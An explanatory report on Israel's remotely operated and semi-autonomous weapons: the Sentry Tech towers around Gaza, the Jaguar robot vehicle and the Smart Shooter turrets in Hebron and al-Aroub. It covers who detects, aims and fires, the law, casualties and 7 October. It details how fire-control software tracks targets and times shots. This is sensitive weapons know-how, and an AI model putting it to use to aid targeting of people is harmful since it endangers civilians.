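# Israel's automated border and checkpoint weapons: Sentry Tech, the Jaguar and Smart Shooter

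## The places, the machines and what "automated" means here

Since about 2007 the Israeli army has kept machine guns on towers around the Gaza Strip that soldiers fire remotely, using a screen. In 2021 it announced an armed vehicle that drives itself along the same border, and in 2022 it installed small turrets above a checkpoint and a refugee camp in the West Bank. The people in front of these guns are mostly Palestinians living under Israeli military occupation or, in Gaza, under a degree of Israeli control whose legal classification is disputed. The three systems differ a good deal in what the machinery does, though headlines tend to call them all automated or robotic.

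### The three systems

The oldest system is Sentry Tech, made by the state-owned Israeli arms company Rafael. The army's Hebrew name for it, Roeh-Yoreh, means "sees, shoots", and English-language reports often call it See-Shoot. It is a chain of remote weapon stations, which are guns on motorised mounts with cameras. An operator elsewhere aims and fires the guns from a screen. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza*, which draws on press reports from 2007, describes guns in pillboxes behind folding shields, with optical fibre running back to an operations centre. Its estimate that the guns can cover ground 1 to 1.5 km deep is based on a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives the calibre as 7.62 mm, which is lighter but also lethal.

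The Jaguar is a six-wheeled vehicle that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) developed with Israel Aerospace Industries, another state-owned manufacturer. In April 2021, the IDF's *‘Jaguar’* (2021) presented it as a replacement for soldiers on the Gaza border. The vehicle carries a 7.62 mm machine gun and can fire while moving.

Smart Shooter, a private company in northern Israel, makes fire-control systems, which are sensors and software that work out where and when a gun must fire to hit a target. Its turrets appeared in the city of Hebron and at the al-Aroub refugee camp in autumn 2022. They can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, according to the Associated Press' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). Such munitions are less-lethal weapons, meant to disperse or stop people without killing them, though they can still kill or maim. The army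 has ruled out live bullets for the Hebron turret. It said at first that the trial there would use only sponge-tipped bullets, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, an article republished by AURDIP, a French academics' association. By November 2022 the army was also listing tear gas.

### Five steps in firing a gun

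To shoot at someone, a person or machine must detect them, identify who they are and what they are doing, aim, decide to shoot, and fire. These five steps overlap in practice, since soldiers often aim before deciding whether to shoot. Separating them is still useful because a machine can take over one step without taking over the others.

A soldier with a rifle does all five. He sees a figure near a fence, judges whether it is a farmer or a gunman, aims, decides whether to shoot and, if so, pulls the trigger. He may see wrongly or judge badly, but it is clear that he did the seeing and the judging.

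A landmine leaves almost nothing for a person to do at the moment it explodes. Its pressure plate detects weight and identifies nothing else about the victim, so a child who treads hard enough sets off the same blast as a soldier. The mine needs no aiming because the victim is standing on it. Whoever laid it made the decision, perhaps years before and without a particular person in mind, and the fuse does the firing.

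The table covers the same steps for the three Israeli systems. Most of its information comes from the army and the companies that make them.

| Step | Sentry Tech towers | Jaguar vehicle | Smart Shooter turrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors, and soldiers watching camera feeds | Cameras and sensors on the vehicle; observers watching | Soldiers watching camera feeds |
| Identify | Soldier | Soldier, as far as the army has described it | Soldier |
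| Aim | Soldier, by remote control; on some accounts software can hold the aim | Soldier, by remote control | Soldier picks the person; software keeps the gun on them |
| Decide | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier |
| Fire | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier gives the command; software times the shot |

The table's top rows are the least certain. Ten years ago, a reporter for NPR (2016), the American public radio network, watched soldiers at screens on the Gaza border do much of the detection themselves. When a Gazan came too close to the fence, a soldier marked the spot with a red diamond, a siren sounded, and the information went up the chain of command. The army describes the Jaguar as a robot that surveils the border to "identify and thwart terrorist activities", with observers and commanders in "full operational control", but doesn't explain whether software or an observer does the identifying.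 Smart Shooter advertises automated target detection on a related product, the Smash Hopper, a 15 kg remote mount for an assault rifle described in Lappin's *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*. The Associated Press' account of the West Bank turrets covers tracking and timing but not automatic detection.

The bottom row lists the only place where software chooses the moment to fire, as a rifleman used to do. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, told the Associated Press that a person always selects the target and the munition. After the soldier approves the shot, the turret fires only once its algorithms have accounted for distance, wind and speed.

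### What the terms mean

Under remote control, a person directs the machine's movements from a distance. Sentry Tech's guns mainly work this way, although according to some published descriptions they can acquire and track a target on their own. Even in those descriptions, a person has to fire. A semi-autonomous system does some tasks itself, such as driving or tracking, and leaves others to an operator. The Jaguar and the Smart Shooter turrets are both semi-autonomous, for different reasons, and the Sentry Tech towers would be too if they can track a target on their own.

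"Human in the loop" concerns the fourth step and means that the weapon can fire only at a target a person has chosen or approved. A looser arrangement, "human on the loop", lets the weapon fire by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, define it in nearly the same words. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, but the Defense Department's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes them. The ICRC also states that self-navigation, or "locking on" to a target already defined, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, so neither the Jaguar's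 driving nor the Smart Shooter's tracking is enough to qualify. If the army and the makers describe them accurately, none of the three systems is an autonomous weapon under either definition.

A weapon's classification can depend on orders as much as on hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine keeps an operator in charge. A change of policy or a software setting could move such a gun from one category to another, and people standing under it would see no difference. Defense Industry Daily wrote that the See-Shoot guns still needed a human to fire them "for now".

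The term "semi-autonomous" can also mislead. The Pentagon uses it for a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected. The Israeli army applies it to the Jaguar chiefly because the vehicle can drive to a set destination and get around obstacles. If its gun is under remote control, a self-driving vehicle is no more autonomous as a weapon than a remotely controlled gun tower.

Press descriptions add to the confusion. Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* opens by calling the same device remote-controlled. Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says* is about See-Shoot towers, whose guns fire only when an operator fires them. The term "AI gun" indicates that a weapon uses software, but not which step the software performs. Both words in "killer robot" are wrong for the Hebron turret, because it fires less-lethal munitions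 and a soldier picks the targets. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper now at a Washington think tank, did use the phrase when the Associated Press asked him about the turrets, but his complaint was that no international norms exist for such weapons, and he expected deadly versions in time. Calling Smart Shooter's systems simply "remote-controlled" understates their automation, because software helps aim them.

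### Gaza: the fence and the Yellow Line

The Gaza Strip is about 40 km long and 11 km wide, and more than two million people live there. Israel captured it in 1967, along with the West Bank, and in 2005 withdrew its troops and removed its 21 settlements. The army kept enforcing a no-go zone of varying width on the Gazan side of the fence. Shortly before the withdrawal, Gabi Ashkenazi, the army's outgoing deputy chief of staff, said in an interview quoted by Defense Industry Daily that the army would no longer have territory to fall back on, so it would use networked cameras to gain time. The See-Shoot guns came out of that plan.

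In 2021 Israel finished a $1.1 billion upgrade of its whole land border with Gaza, roughly 65 km. The Associated Press' *Hamas Posted Video of Mock Attack Weeks Before Border Breach* (2023) describes a fence up to six metres high, with night-vision cameras, razor wire and seismic sensors to detect tunnelling. Concrete towers topped with remote-controlled machine guns replaced manned guard posts. Fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, broke through the barrier on 7 October 2023 and killed around 1,200 people in Israel. The war that followed has killed more than 73,000 people in Gaza, according to its Health Ministry.

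Since the ceasefire of October 2025, the boundary most Gazans have to fear has been well inside the territory. Under the deal, Israeli troops pulled back to the Yellow Line. The army has since kept pushing the line forward, as Ben Kimon and Halabi (2026) reported in *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say*. In November 2026 tanks went beyond it in central Gaza, which some residents called the first ground raid since the truce. Nearly the whole population lives on the coastal side of the line. On the other side, Israeli forces have levelled most of the buildings, so the old perimeter fence now borders land that the army holds and has largely emptied.

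Nobody has defined the line precisely. In *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home*, al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj (2026) reported that yellow concrete blocks mark it in places and that residents of several districts say troops keep moving the blocks forward. They also reported that Israel effectively controlled an estimated 64 percent of Gaza by late April 2026. By November the figure was two-thirds, according to al-Mughrabi (2026) in *Israeli military begins a new thrust in Gaza, witnesses say*.

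The army is also building earthworks along the line. Satellite images showed more than 14 miles (23 km) of new embankment by July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Israel is building a miles-long earthen barrier inside Gaza, entrenching its division* (2026). On 1 December the army announced that it had completed the southern part, a trench and an embankment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF fortifies Gaza's Yellow Line with new defensive barrier*. The article describes a "security zone" around the line with intelligence and technological assets, which may or may not include remote weapon stations.

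### Hebron and al-Aroub

Hebron is the largest city in the southern West Bank. Under a 1997 agreement, the Palestinian Authority, the limited Palestinian self-government, runs most of the city, while the Israeli army kept control of the centre, where Israeli settlers live among a much larger Palestinian population. Shuhada Street, once a main street of Palestinian Hebron, runs through the centre. In 1994 a settler, Baruch Goldstein, shot dead 29 Muslim worshippers in the nearby Ibrahimi Mosque, and in the years afterwards the army closed much of the street to Palestinians. The Smart Shooter turret stands over a checkpoint there, where there have been demonstrations and clashes. Issa Amro, a Hebron activist who has campaigned against the turret, says hundreds of people pass under it.

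Two turrets sit on top of a guard tower overlooking Al-Aroub, a crowded hillside refugee camp north of the city. The soldiers who fire them remotely are inside a guard tower, only a short distance away. Young men from the camp throw stones and firebombs at soldiers, and soldiers raid the camp, almost nightly by some accounts.

### Occupation, and the rules for firing

Territory counts as occupied when it is under the actual authority of a hostile army. By that test the West Bank, including Hebron and al-Aroub, has been occupied since 1967, as the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024) reaffirmed. Israel holds that its occupation of Gaza ended with the 2005 withdrawal. The court, which is the UN's highest, took a middle position. It reasoned that an occupation does not require troops on the ground, and that after 2005 Israel still controlled Gaza's borders,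 airspace, trade and buffer zone. It concluded that Israel kept duties under the law of occupation in proportion to that control. The judges also held, by eleven votes to four according to the Atlantic Council's *Israel claims it is no longer occupying the Gaza Strip* (2024), that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory was unlawful. The opinion is not binding, Israel rejects it, and it predates the Yellow Line. But the court's test is control, and an army that physically holds two-thirds of Gaza plainly has more control there than it had in 2022.

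According to the International Court of Justice, the laws of war and human rights law both apply in occupied territory, and they have quite different rules on opening fire. The status of the territory therefore does not settle when a soldier may shoot.

Under combat rules, soldiers may attack enemy fighters because they are fighters, even if they are not threatening anyone at that moment. Soldiers may target civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Unintended harm to civilians is lawful if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers have taken precautions.

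The usual statement of the rules for policing is a set of 1990 UN principles on the use of force and firearms. Officers may shoot to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, after a warning where feasible, and may kill intentionally only when nothing else will save a life. These limits apply whichever organisation the person targeted belongs to. The principles also call for less-lethal weapons to be carefully tested and controlled to protect bystanders.

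Of the five steps, "identify" involves different things under the two sets of rules. The operator has to establish what someone is in combat, but what they are about to do in policing. Remote cameras may help with either, but in policing a soldier has to judge what a stranger on a screen will do in the next few seconds.

Hebron and al-Aroub are the simpler cases because the army describes the turrets there as a means of crowd dispersal, which is police work even when soldiers do it. The ICRC's 2026 paper covers only combat and expressly excludes law enforcement, so its case against autonomous weapons that target people needs further argument to apply in either place.

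At the Gaza fence and the Yellow Line, either set of rules may apply, depending on who is approaching and why. An armed squad cutting the wire is a matter of combat, but a farmer, a scavenger or an unarmed protester is not. Neither set allows shooting someone merely for being in a forbidden place, which makes some of the recorded statements troubling. In 2007 a senior Israeli official, quoted by Defense Industry Daily, defended the See-Shoot guns by saying that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence". The Associated Press reported that in 2026 some soldiers posted along the Yellow Line spoke of orders to kill anyone who crossed it and said they did not always know whom they were firing on. The army says its troops fire on people they believe to be militants who threaten them, but the dead have included children.

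## Remote control: the See-Shoot towers around Gaza

### From movement to shot

When someone in Gaza walks towards the fence at night, a ground sensor, an aircraft or a soldier watching a camera feed detects the movement. NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* reports from the observation room at Nahal Oz, an army base beside the border, where each soldier had three screens with five views apiece and could switch between colour, black-and-white and heat images. Whoever spots the person raises the alarm.

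*Weapons* (2010), an article on the military news site StrategyPage, describes armoured towers about 15 feet (4.6 metres) tall and six feet (1.8 metres) across, each with a machine gun inside a shelter at the top. A soldier at the control centre opens the shelter, brings out the gun and looks through its camera, which magnifies and works in the dark. The army added a radar for foggy nights. In *Israel’s Video Game Killing Technology*, the journalist Jonathan Cook compares the controls to a PlayStation joystick.

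*Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (Barbara Opall-Rome, Defense News, 2007) reports that operators push the fire button only after a target has been "verified and authorized for destruction". Shachtman (2009), summarising that article, specifies that a commander has to approve. Neither source explains how the commander checks the target. If the commander looks only at the operator's camera feed, the approval is a second judgement based on the same evidence.

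In practice, soldiers often aim the first shots to miss. Rotem Horowitz monitored camera feeds for two years at another base, near Re'im. She said in *Failure at the Fence*, a late 2023 documentary by The Washington Post and the PBS series Frontline, that observers had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before acting against anyone. If someone only came close to the fence, she said, observers would usually "shoot near them" to scare them off.

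### Calibre, range, spacing and cost

Published accounts disagree about the calibre of the towers' guns, which largely determines how far into Gaza they can shoot. Defense News, citing the army's weekly journal, reported an initial plan for a 0.5-inch (12.7 mm) machine gun in each of several pillboxes. PBS found guns of that size in 2023, but Aviation Week gives the calibre as 7.62 mm. StrategyPage lists both, with a range of 2,000 metres for the heavier gun and 800 metres for the lighter one. A mixture of the two along the fence would reconcile these reports.

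The sources differ more on spacing. StrategyPage estimated that 16 or 17 towers could cover the whole border, which it took to be 51 km long. That spacing, roughly one tower every three kilometres, works only with the heavier gun, since two 7.62 mm guns that far apart would leave about a kilometre and a half uncovered between them. PBS and Cook put the towers a few hundred yards or metres apart, which would require more than a hundred along a 40-mile barrier. However, StrategyPage was estimating a minimum, while PBS was describing what stood there 13 years later.

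The gun mount is Rafael's Samson Jr., which the company also fits to armoured vehicles. According to Defense Industry Daily, the towers are part of a $780 million programme, developed by the Israeli company Elbit Systems, to modernise the army's command and communications network. That sum covers far more than guns, so the price of a tower can't be worked out from it.

### The "automated kill zone"

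In June 2007, Opall-Rome reported a plan for "automated kill zones" around Gaza that sounded more drastic than the system the army went on to use. The planned system was then in the last stage of operational testing. Each gun was to enforce a no-go zone nearly 1,500 metres deep, and one control centre could run up to 15 stations. According to Shachtman's summary, the longer-term aim was a closed loop between sensor and gun. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) begins by describing sensors that "would shoot anything" entering the border strip, but a few lines later it says an operator would authorise each target's destruction.

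The army fielded the version with an operator. Cook in 2010, NPR in 2016 and PBS in 2023 describe soldiers controlling the guns remotely, and none reports a gun firing by itself. "Automated kill zone" is therefore a poor description of the towers in service, though a fair one of an ambition.

In 2013 an army spokesperson told Gisha, an Israeli rights group, that Palestinians had to stay 300 metres from the fence. A gun with a range of 1,500 metres reaches five times as far, so most of the ground it covered was land where Gazans were allowed to be.

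In *Robotic Guns*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2007) called the system "philosophically no different than land mines". Many of his readers disagreed, pointing out that a person still decided whether to shoot and that the army could switch the guns off when a war ended. One commenter, Pat Cahalan, noticed that anyone who could jam the remote control could disable the guns, a weakness that mines do not have.

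### The operators, and why the army wanted them indoors

Most of the operators are young women doing their military service. When NPR visited Nahal Oz, everyone watching the screens was female, and the commander, Orr Israeli, was 20. "Girls do it the best," she told the reporter, because they felt obligated to the mission and did not take their eyes off the screen. StrategyPage reported that shifts lasted four hours because staring at a monitor is tiring. The room at Nahal Oz controlled both a camera and a machine gun a couple of miles away, so operators spent long stretches watching farmers and donkeys but might also have to shoot someone. Cook's comparison to a video game suggests that distance makes killing easier, and critics later made the same charge about the turret in Hebron.

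The army's stated reasons mostly concerned its own soldiers. Patrols along the fence faced bombs, ambushes and sniper fire, and Ashkenazi, the deputy chief of staff who explained the concept in 2005, said the army could not let its troops be "sitting ducks". Palestinian fighters had captured a soldier in 2006, and an Israeli official told Defense News that the guns would help prevent the next kidnapping. Cook wrote, in a passage that the journalist Antony Loewenstein reproduced, that the army also admitted that recruitment was falling and that the public was less willing to risk death in combat. Giora Katz, a vice president of Rafael, which was selling unmanned machines, expected them to make up at least a third of the machines the army used on land, at sea and in the air within a decade.

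Defense Industry Daily added a condition that would matter later: technology was to replace exposed patrols "while keeping infantry in reserve".

### How many people the guns have killed

The common claim that See-Shoot has killed "dozens" of Palestinians goes back at least to a 2010 StrategyPage article, which gives no source, names, dates or places. It says that dozens of "terrorists" died trying to reach the areas the towers guarded, and that many more fled when the remote-controlled guns opened fire. It doesn't attribute all the deaths to those guns, so patrols, tanks or aircraft could have killed some of them. An earlier article on the same site, StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), describes the fence in almost the same words and claims that no attacker had ever got through it and survived. The number may be right, but the 2010 article is almost worthless as evidence for it.

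A much smaller but better-sourced figure comes from Cook, who reported in 2010 that the army had acknowledged at least two killings with the system in December. This is still a journalist's account of what the army admitted, and it is only a minimum for one month.

Records of shootings near the fence are far more detailed, but they seldom identify the gun. Human Rights Watch (2014) investigated seven incidents between 2 January and 1 March 2014 in which Israeli forces shot civilians there, killing four and wounding five. The dead included Adnan Abu Khater, a 16-year-old on a picnic with school friends about 600 metres from the fence, and Amina Qdeih, a 58-year-old woman with an intellectual disability who got lost after a wedding. The army did not claim any of the nine were taking part in military operations.

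In some of these cases, the shots appear to have come from soldiers rather than tower guns. A cousin of Abu Khater's said that a soldier stepped out of a Humvee and fired, and a wounded journalist watched the soldier who shot him take aim. In other cases, the weapon is unknown. Nobody saw who killed Bilal Oweidah, who was photographing deer when a single bullet hit him in the chest. His cousin assumed it was a distant sniper. Qdeih's relatives only heard the shots, about ten in a row, in the dark. The closest link to a tower is a UN human rights office report that Israeli forces fired 20 times from a watchtower at farmers near Beit Hanoun in December 2013. Those shots might have come from a remote gun or a soldier with a rifle.

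These findings therefore can't be added to See-Shoot's record, but they are relevant to how the army used the zone that the guns were built to enforce. Horowitz's account of shooting near people matches what both army spokespeople and Palestinian witnesses told Human Rights Watch: warning shots came first, then shots at the legs, then shots to kill. Human Rights Watch objects that ignoring a warning does not make a civilian a lawful target. Even shots that miss do harm. The UN estimated that live fire had put up to 35 percent of Gaza's farmland off limits.

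Investigations might have shown which weapon fired in at least a few cases. From 2005 through 2013, the Gaza-based Palestinian Centre for Human Rights filed about two dozen complaints over deaths and injuries near the perimeter. According to the group, the army opened no criminal investigations in response.

### 7 October 2023

*Hamas and Hezbollah's drone warfare poses new threats to Israel's security* (Bohbot, 2024) reports that when Hamas attacked on the morning of 7 October, small drones dropped explosives on observation towers and gun positions under cover of heavy rocket fire. A Bloomberg article republished by Stars and Stripes says the drones also targeted communications equipment, and that drones of this kind cost as little as $6,500 online. Fighters then broke through the fence, which Israel had finished upgrading less than two years earlier.

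The Washington Post and Frontline reconstructed the attack from hundreds of videos, photographs and recordings. They verified attacks on at least two Sentry Tech towers, including one near Kfar Aza that drones struck twice. Other videos showed towers under fire from the ground. The reporters could not tell from the footage how badly the guns were damaged, but at least one still worked. Video from a tower near Kissufim shows its gun firing on a group of approaching fighters. By about 6:40 a.m., little more than ten minutes after the rockets began, the barrier had largely failed.

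Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once headed the army's fence administration, thought the loss of command did more harm than the loss of any one tower. He told the Post that the whole area depended on a single control system, which Hamas cut. Helicopters arrived but could not shoot, because nobody on the ground could tell the crews who was where. A remote gun also depends on communications. Drones could have bombed a manned post too, but a surviving soldier could have kept shooting even if the radio had failed.

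Tirza also said the fence was meant to stop "one, two, three terrorists" and not an army. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, the inquiries that the Israeli army presented in February 2025 found that some 5,500 attackers had entered through 114 breaches, with 57 drones overhead. The government had earlier spoken of about 30 breaches. Even undamaged guns might well have failed against so many people crossing in so many places.

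JNS's account of the inquiries does not mention the gun towers. The army blamed both a policy of "conflict management" towards Hamas and intelligence officers who obtained the group's attack plan in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic. The army received the first signs of an attack at around 9 p.m. the evening before.

Critics have put more emphasis on the technology. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure*, by a specialist in how organisations fail, blames a fixation on technological solutions that left the barrier with few backups. In 2019 Colonel Yehuda Vach had warned in an army journal that the fence gave people a false sense of safety. Liran Antebi, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told an interviewer that defence officials had dismissed her warnings about small drones. Maintenance was also poor, with three of the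 seven surveillance balloons along the border out of service that morning.

But the same magazine article lists causes unrelated to guns or sensors. The army had moved three battalions from the Gaza border to the West Bank a few days earlier. It had cut training and reserves, promotion had become political, and many commanders waited for orders. Warnings from allies were ignored. A working anti-drone system would not have returned those battalions to the border, although Sentrycs, whose system was days away from its final tests there, said the system "could have been a game-changer".

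The charge of over-reliance is strongest as a criticism of how the army planned its forces. Analysts misread Hamas's intentions despite having the plan, and the sensors were not to blame for that. But the army had bought See-Shoot partly so that it could keep fewer soldiers at the fence, and years of apparent success made it easier to thin out the troops behind it. The 2007 concept assumed infantry in reserve, but on 7 October too few were close enough to help when the screens went dark. Peter Lerner, an army spokesman, came close to conceding this when he told the Post that the failure was of "the whole concept of operations".

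### Guns on cranes, 2026

The idea of using elevated guns to guard off-limits ground survived the collapse of the fence. By April 2026, TRT World, the Turkish state broadcaster, had reported metal towers with machine guns near the Yellow Line. Reports of guns on cranes followed in June.

The main source is the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (2026), a statement of 16 June. The group's field researchers counted "military lifters equipped with machine guns" at 23 locations on the Israeli-held side of the line. The statement also described watchtowers and lifters with cameras and machine guns, "some of which are operated remotely". That phrase covers the watchtowers too, so it does not establish how many of the 23 lifters have remote guns. Two weeks later, *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026) reported that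 all 23 were remotely operated, which the group had not claimed.

Tamer Nahed, a journalist in Gaza, said the cranes were about 30 metres high. According to the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, they let troops watch and fire across residential areas as far as the coast. This is plausible in places, because Israel holds two-thirds of the territory and the area left to Gazans averages only about three kilometres across. StrategyPage gives the range of a heavy machine gun as 2,000 metres, but the reports do not give the calibre of the crane guns. *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* (Mohanna and Bigot, 2026) reports that residents were staying off rooftops and avoiding open ground.

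"Automatic" in that headline may only mean that the guns keep firing while someone holds the trigger, as all machine guns do. No public evidence shows who makes the crane-mounted guns, or whether software helps to detect people or aim. They may be Rafael stations on a new kind of tower, or something much simpler.

On 19 June UNICEF spokesman James Elder said that a 12-year-old girl had been "shot in the chest with live ammunition from a crane-mounted gun" in her tent that week. UNICEF's *Geneva Palais Briefing* (2026) lists her among the injured. Elder did not say where it happened or how the agency knew which weapon had fired. His statement is still the clearest attribution of a particular casualty to one of these guns, and UNICEF has staff in Gaza.

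The cranes' role in the deaths is less certain. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights described two men killed in parts of Gaza City "widely exposed" to the cranes. Mohammed Abu Hassira, 19, was shot near a cultural centre. Khalil al-Masri, 43, was shot while sitting with friends at a café. The group said the origin of the bullet that hit al-Masri was unidentified, but that the fire reportedly came from the direction of Israeli positions and cranes. Nahed wrote on X that the cranes had killed three people within two days, including a five-year-old girl. The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (2026) repeated his claim without independent confirmation. Other shootings that week had no reported connection with a crane, including one that killed a 13-year-old boy in his tent near Khan Younis.

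Neither The New Arab nor Carroll reported any comment from the Israeli army on the cranes. *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line* (Green Shaulov, 2026) reported complaints from field commanders that their troops now had to use arrest procedures instead of lethal fire near the Yellow Line. The army replied that month that its rules on opening fire had not changed.

On 8 July the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) demanded that the defence minister and the army's southern commander cancel the policy of firing on civilians for being near the Yellow Line or crossing it. ACRI's *Civilians Near or Crossing Gaza's Yellow Line Face Death* (2026) cites the line's shifting and poorly marked route, which means a person within range of a crane may not know which side they are on.

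## Automated driving and aiming: the Jaguar and Smart Shooter

### From the Guardium to the Jaguar

Towers cannot move, so the army kept sending patrols along the Gaza fence, and Israeli companies kept trying to build patrol vehicles that needed no soldiers on board. StrategyPage's *Droids You Don’t Want To Encounter* (2021) describes an early attempt, the AvantGuard of 2006, a two-seat buggy with a machine-gun turret that could follow a planned route. Two operators were meant to control a dozen or more. It worked in industrial parks but not in the desert along the Gaza border, where too many obstacles could block it.

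The Guardium followed in 2008. It used the same buggy but had better sensors and software, and could drive a pre-programmed route or be steered by an operator. Its makers pitched it as an emergency vehicle for isolated stretches of border, where it would reach an intruder before soldiers could. Israel Aerospace Industries and Elbit built it through a joint venture. They closed the venture in 2016, but the army kept the vehicle in service.

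The Jaguar of 2021 weighs about 1.5 tonnes, roughly as much as a family car. It drives itself off-road, which is harder than driving on a street because open ground has no lanes or kerbs to follow. According to StrategyPage, a small radar helps it through fog and dust, and the battery lasts 12 hours. One of the officers behind it told the IDF website that it was "almost like an iRobot" because it can recharge itself.

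An operator controls the Jaguar's gun. The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* (2021) quotes a soldier in an army video as saying "there is always a person in the control room, who handles the incident". The operator can warn people through a loudspeaker before shooting. The same article says the gun sits on a stabilised mount called the Pitbull, whose cameras can pick out a person 1.2 km away by day and 800 metres away at night. Once the operator decides to shoot, using a "touch and fire" interface, the mount adjusts its own aim to follow a moving target. If that is right, software does part of the aiming on the Jaguar too, which the army's public description leaves out.

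The army also says that the Jaguar can self-destruct if an enemy captures it. The National Interest instead describes a device that disables the sensitive parts, and adds that the vehicle can transmit its position, presumably so that a drone can destroy it.

### Whether the Jaguar can fire by itself

StrategyPage goes further than the army and states that the Jaguar can be programmed to "fire autonomously in certain situations", which would make it an autonomous weapon in those situations. StrategyPage cites no source. The National Interest had published much the same claim at least six weeks earlier, quoting the defence journalist Arie Egozi, who wrote that "pre-programmed scenarios" let the vehicle fire autonomously. The two articles may well share a source.

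The army's statement that observers and commanders have "full operational control" does not quite contradict this, because it describes how the army uses the vehicle, while Egozi was writing about what the machine could do. The most useful evidence is the manufacturer's own account in Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders*, a September 2021 article written with the Associated Press. Rani Avni, a manager in the company's autonomous systems division, said "It is possible to make the weapon itself also autonomous," but that this was for the user to decide, and "the maturity of the system or the user is not there yet". The company said it was not offering the capability to customers.

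Avni was talking about the Rex MkII, a larger armed vehicle from the same company, so his remarks apply to the Jaguar only by inference. That inference is fair because StrategyPage describes the two as products of one line of development. Engineers could probably make a Jaguar fire by itself, but no public evidence shows that the army has let one do so.

The National Interest points out that autonomous fire might be desirable when an enemy disrupts the command link. The gun towers depended on such links on 7 October 2023, when Hamas cut the control system. A remotely controlled gun that loses its operator either stops firing or starts choosing its own targets. It is safer for the gun to stop firing near a border where farmers and protesters also walk.

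### What became of it

By mid-September 2021, the armed wing of a small Marxist-Leninist Palestinian group had posted an undated photograph that appeared to show Jaguars on patrol. Israel Hayom reported that month that the army was using the vehicle on the Gaza border. StrategyPage wrote that it had been used "successfully" there but described no incidents. According to The National Interest, the Jaguars were supposed to take over routine patrols, reducing the force guarding the barrier by one battalion. The army had bought the See-Shoot towers partly for the same reason.

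There seem to be no public reports of Jaguars being used since October 2023. Hamas may have destroyed some, the army may have withdrawn them, or they may still be patrolling without anyone writing about it.

Other robots have had plenty of publicity. In October 2024 Israel Aerospace Industries released a video of unmanned M113 armoured personnel carriers and D9 bulldozers in what appeared to be Gaza. Lappin reports in *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system* that observers had already seen M113s there with remote weapon stations and unusual antennas, so some are probably armed. In June 2026 the Jerusalem Post's *Inside the IDF push to deploy smarter, faster robots across the frontlines* reported that several hundred M113s had been converted and thousands more were waiting. The army had been about to sell them for scrap. According to some reports, it has also used them as explosive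 devices.

The robotic bulldozer, which the army calls the Panda, divides the work between operator and machine much as the Jaguar does. An operator can steer it with a controller like a PlayStation's. *Meet Panda, IDF’s driverless D9 bulldozer built to take the first fire* (Shahaf, 2026) reports that the operator can also give it a task, such as clearing a route or building an earth barrier to set dimensions, and leave the machine to do it. Its developers are working towards one operator for a whole fleet, which was the hope for the AvantGuard 20 years ago. That ratio matters more for an armed fleet, because an operator with ten guns has less time to judge each target.

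The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said on 4 November 2026 that robots now frequently enter combat areas before soldiers do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat*. Arutz 7's *מחסלים, הורסים ומטהרים* (2026), a Hebrew news item from later that month, described a robotics unit that can demolish buildings and kill militants from kilometres away, and reported that more and more of its robots were operating in Gaza, Lebanon and the West Bank. It described the controls as joysticks, screens and a button that a person has to press.

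### How SMASH times a shot

Michal Mor and Avshalom Ehrlich founded Smart Shooter, which develops aiming technology, in 2011. Both had worked at Rafael, the maker of the See-Shoot towers. The company's main product is SMASH, a fire-control sight that fits on an ordinary rifle.

According to the defence publisher Janes, software picks out a possible target in the image from the sight's camera and draws a box around it. The shooter selects a target and locks on with a switch near the front of the rifle. The software then follows the target, even if the target or the shooter moves, and predicts where it is going. Smart Shooter's *It's not a standard rifle Optic* tells the buyer to pull the trigger at that point and let SMASH "do the rest".

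After the shooter pulls the trigger, the software delays the shot until the barrel points at the spot where the bullet and the target should meet. It has to wait because a hand-held barrel always moves slightly and the software cannot steer it. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026), a brochure for the current 740-gram sight, lists a "fire timing mechanism" for this purpose. It gives a daytime range of 300 metres against ground targets and 100 metres against small drones.

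The shooter decides whether to fire and at whom, and the software times the shot. In marketing text about shooting someone who is hiding behind a hostage, Smart Shooter credits the computer with the "split-second decision" on the best moment to fire once the shooter has committed.

A short wait between trigger and shot doesn't matter when the target is a drone, but a person can drop a knife or raise their hands during the wait. The software tracks a shape and its movement, and nothing in the company's description suggests that it would detect such a change. The shooter would have to notice and, presumably, release the trigger in time.

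### The Smash Hopper

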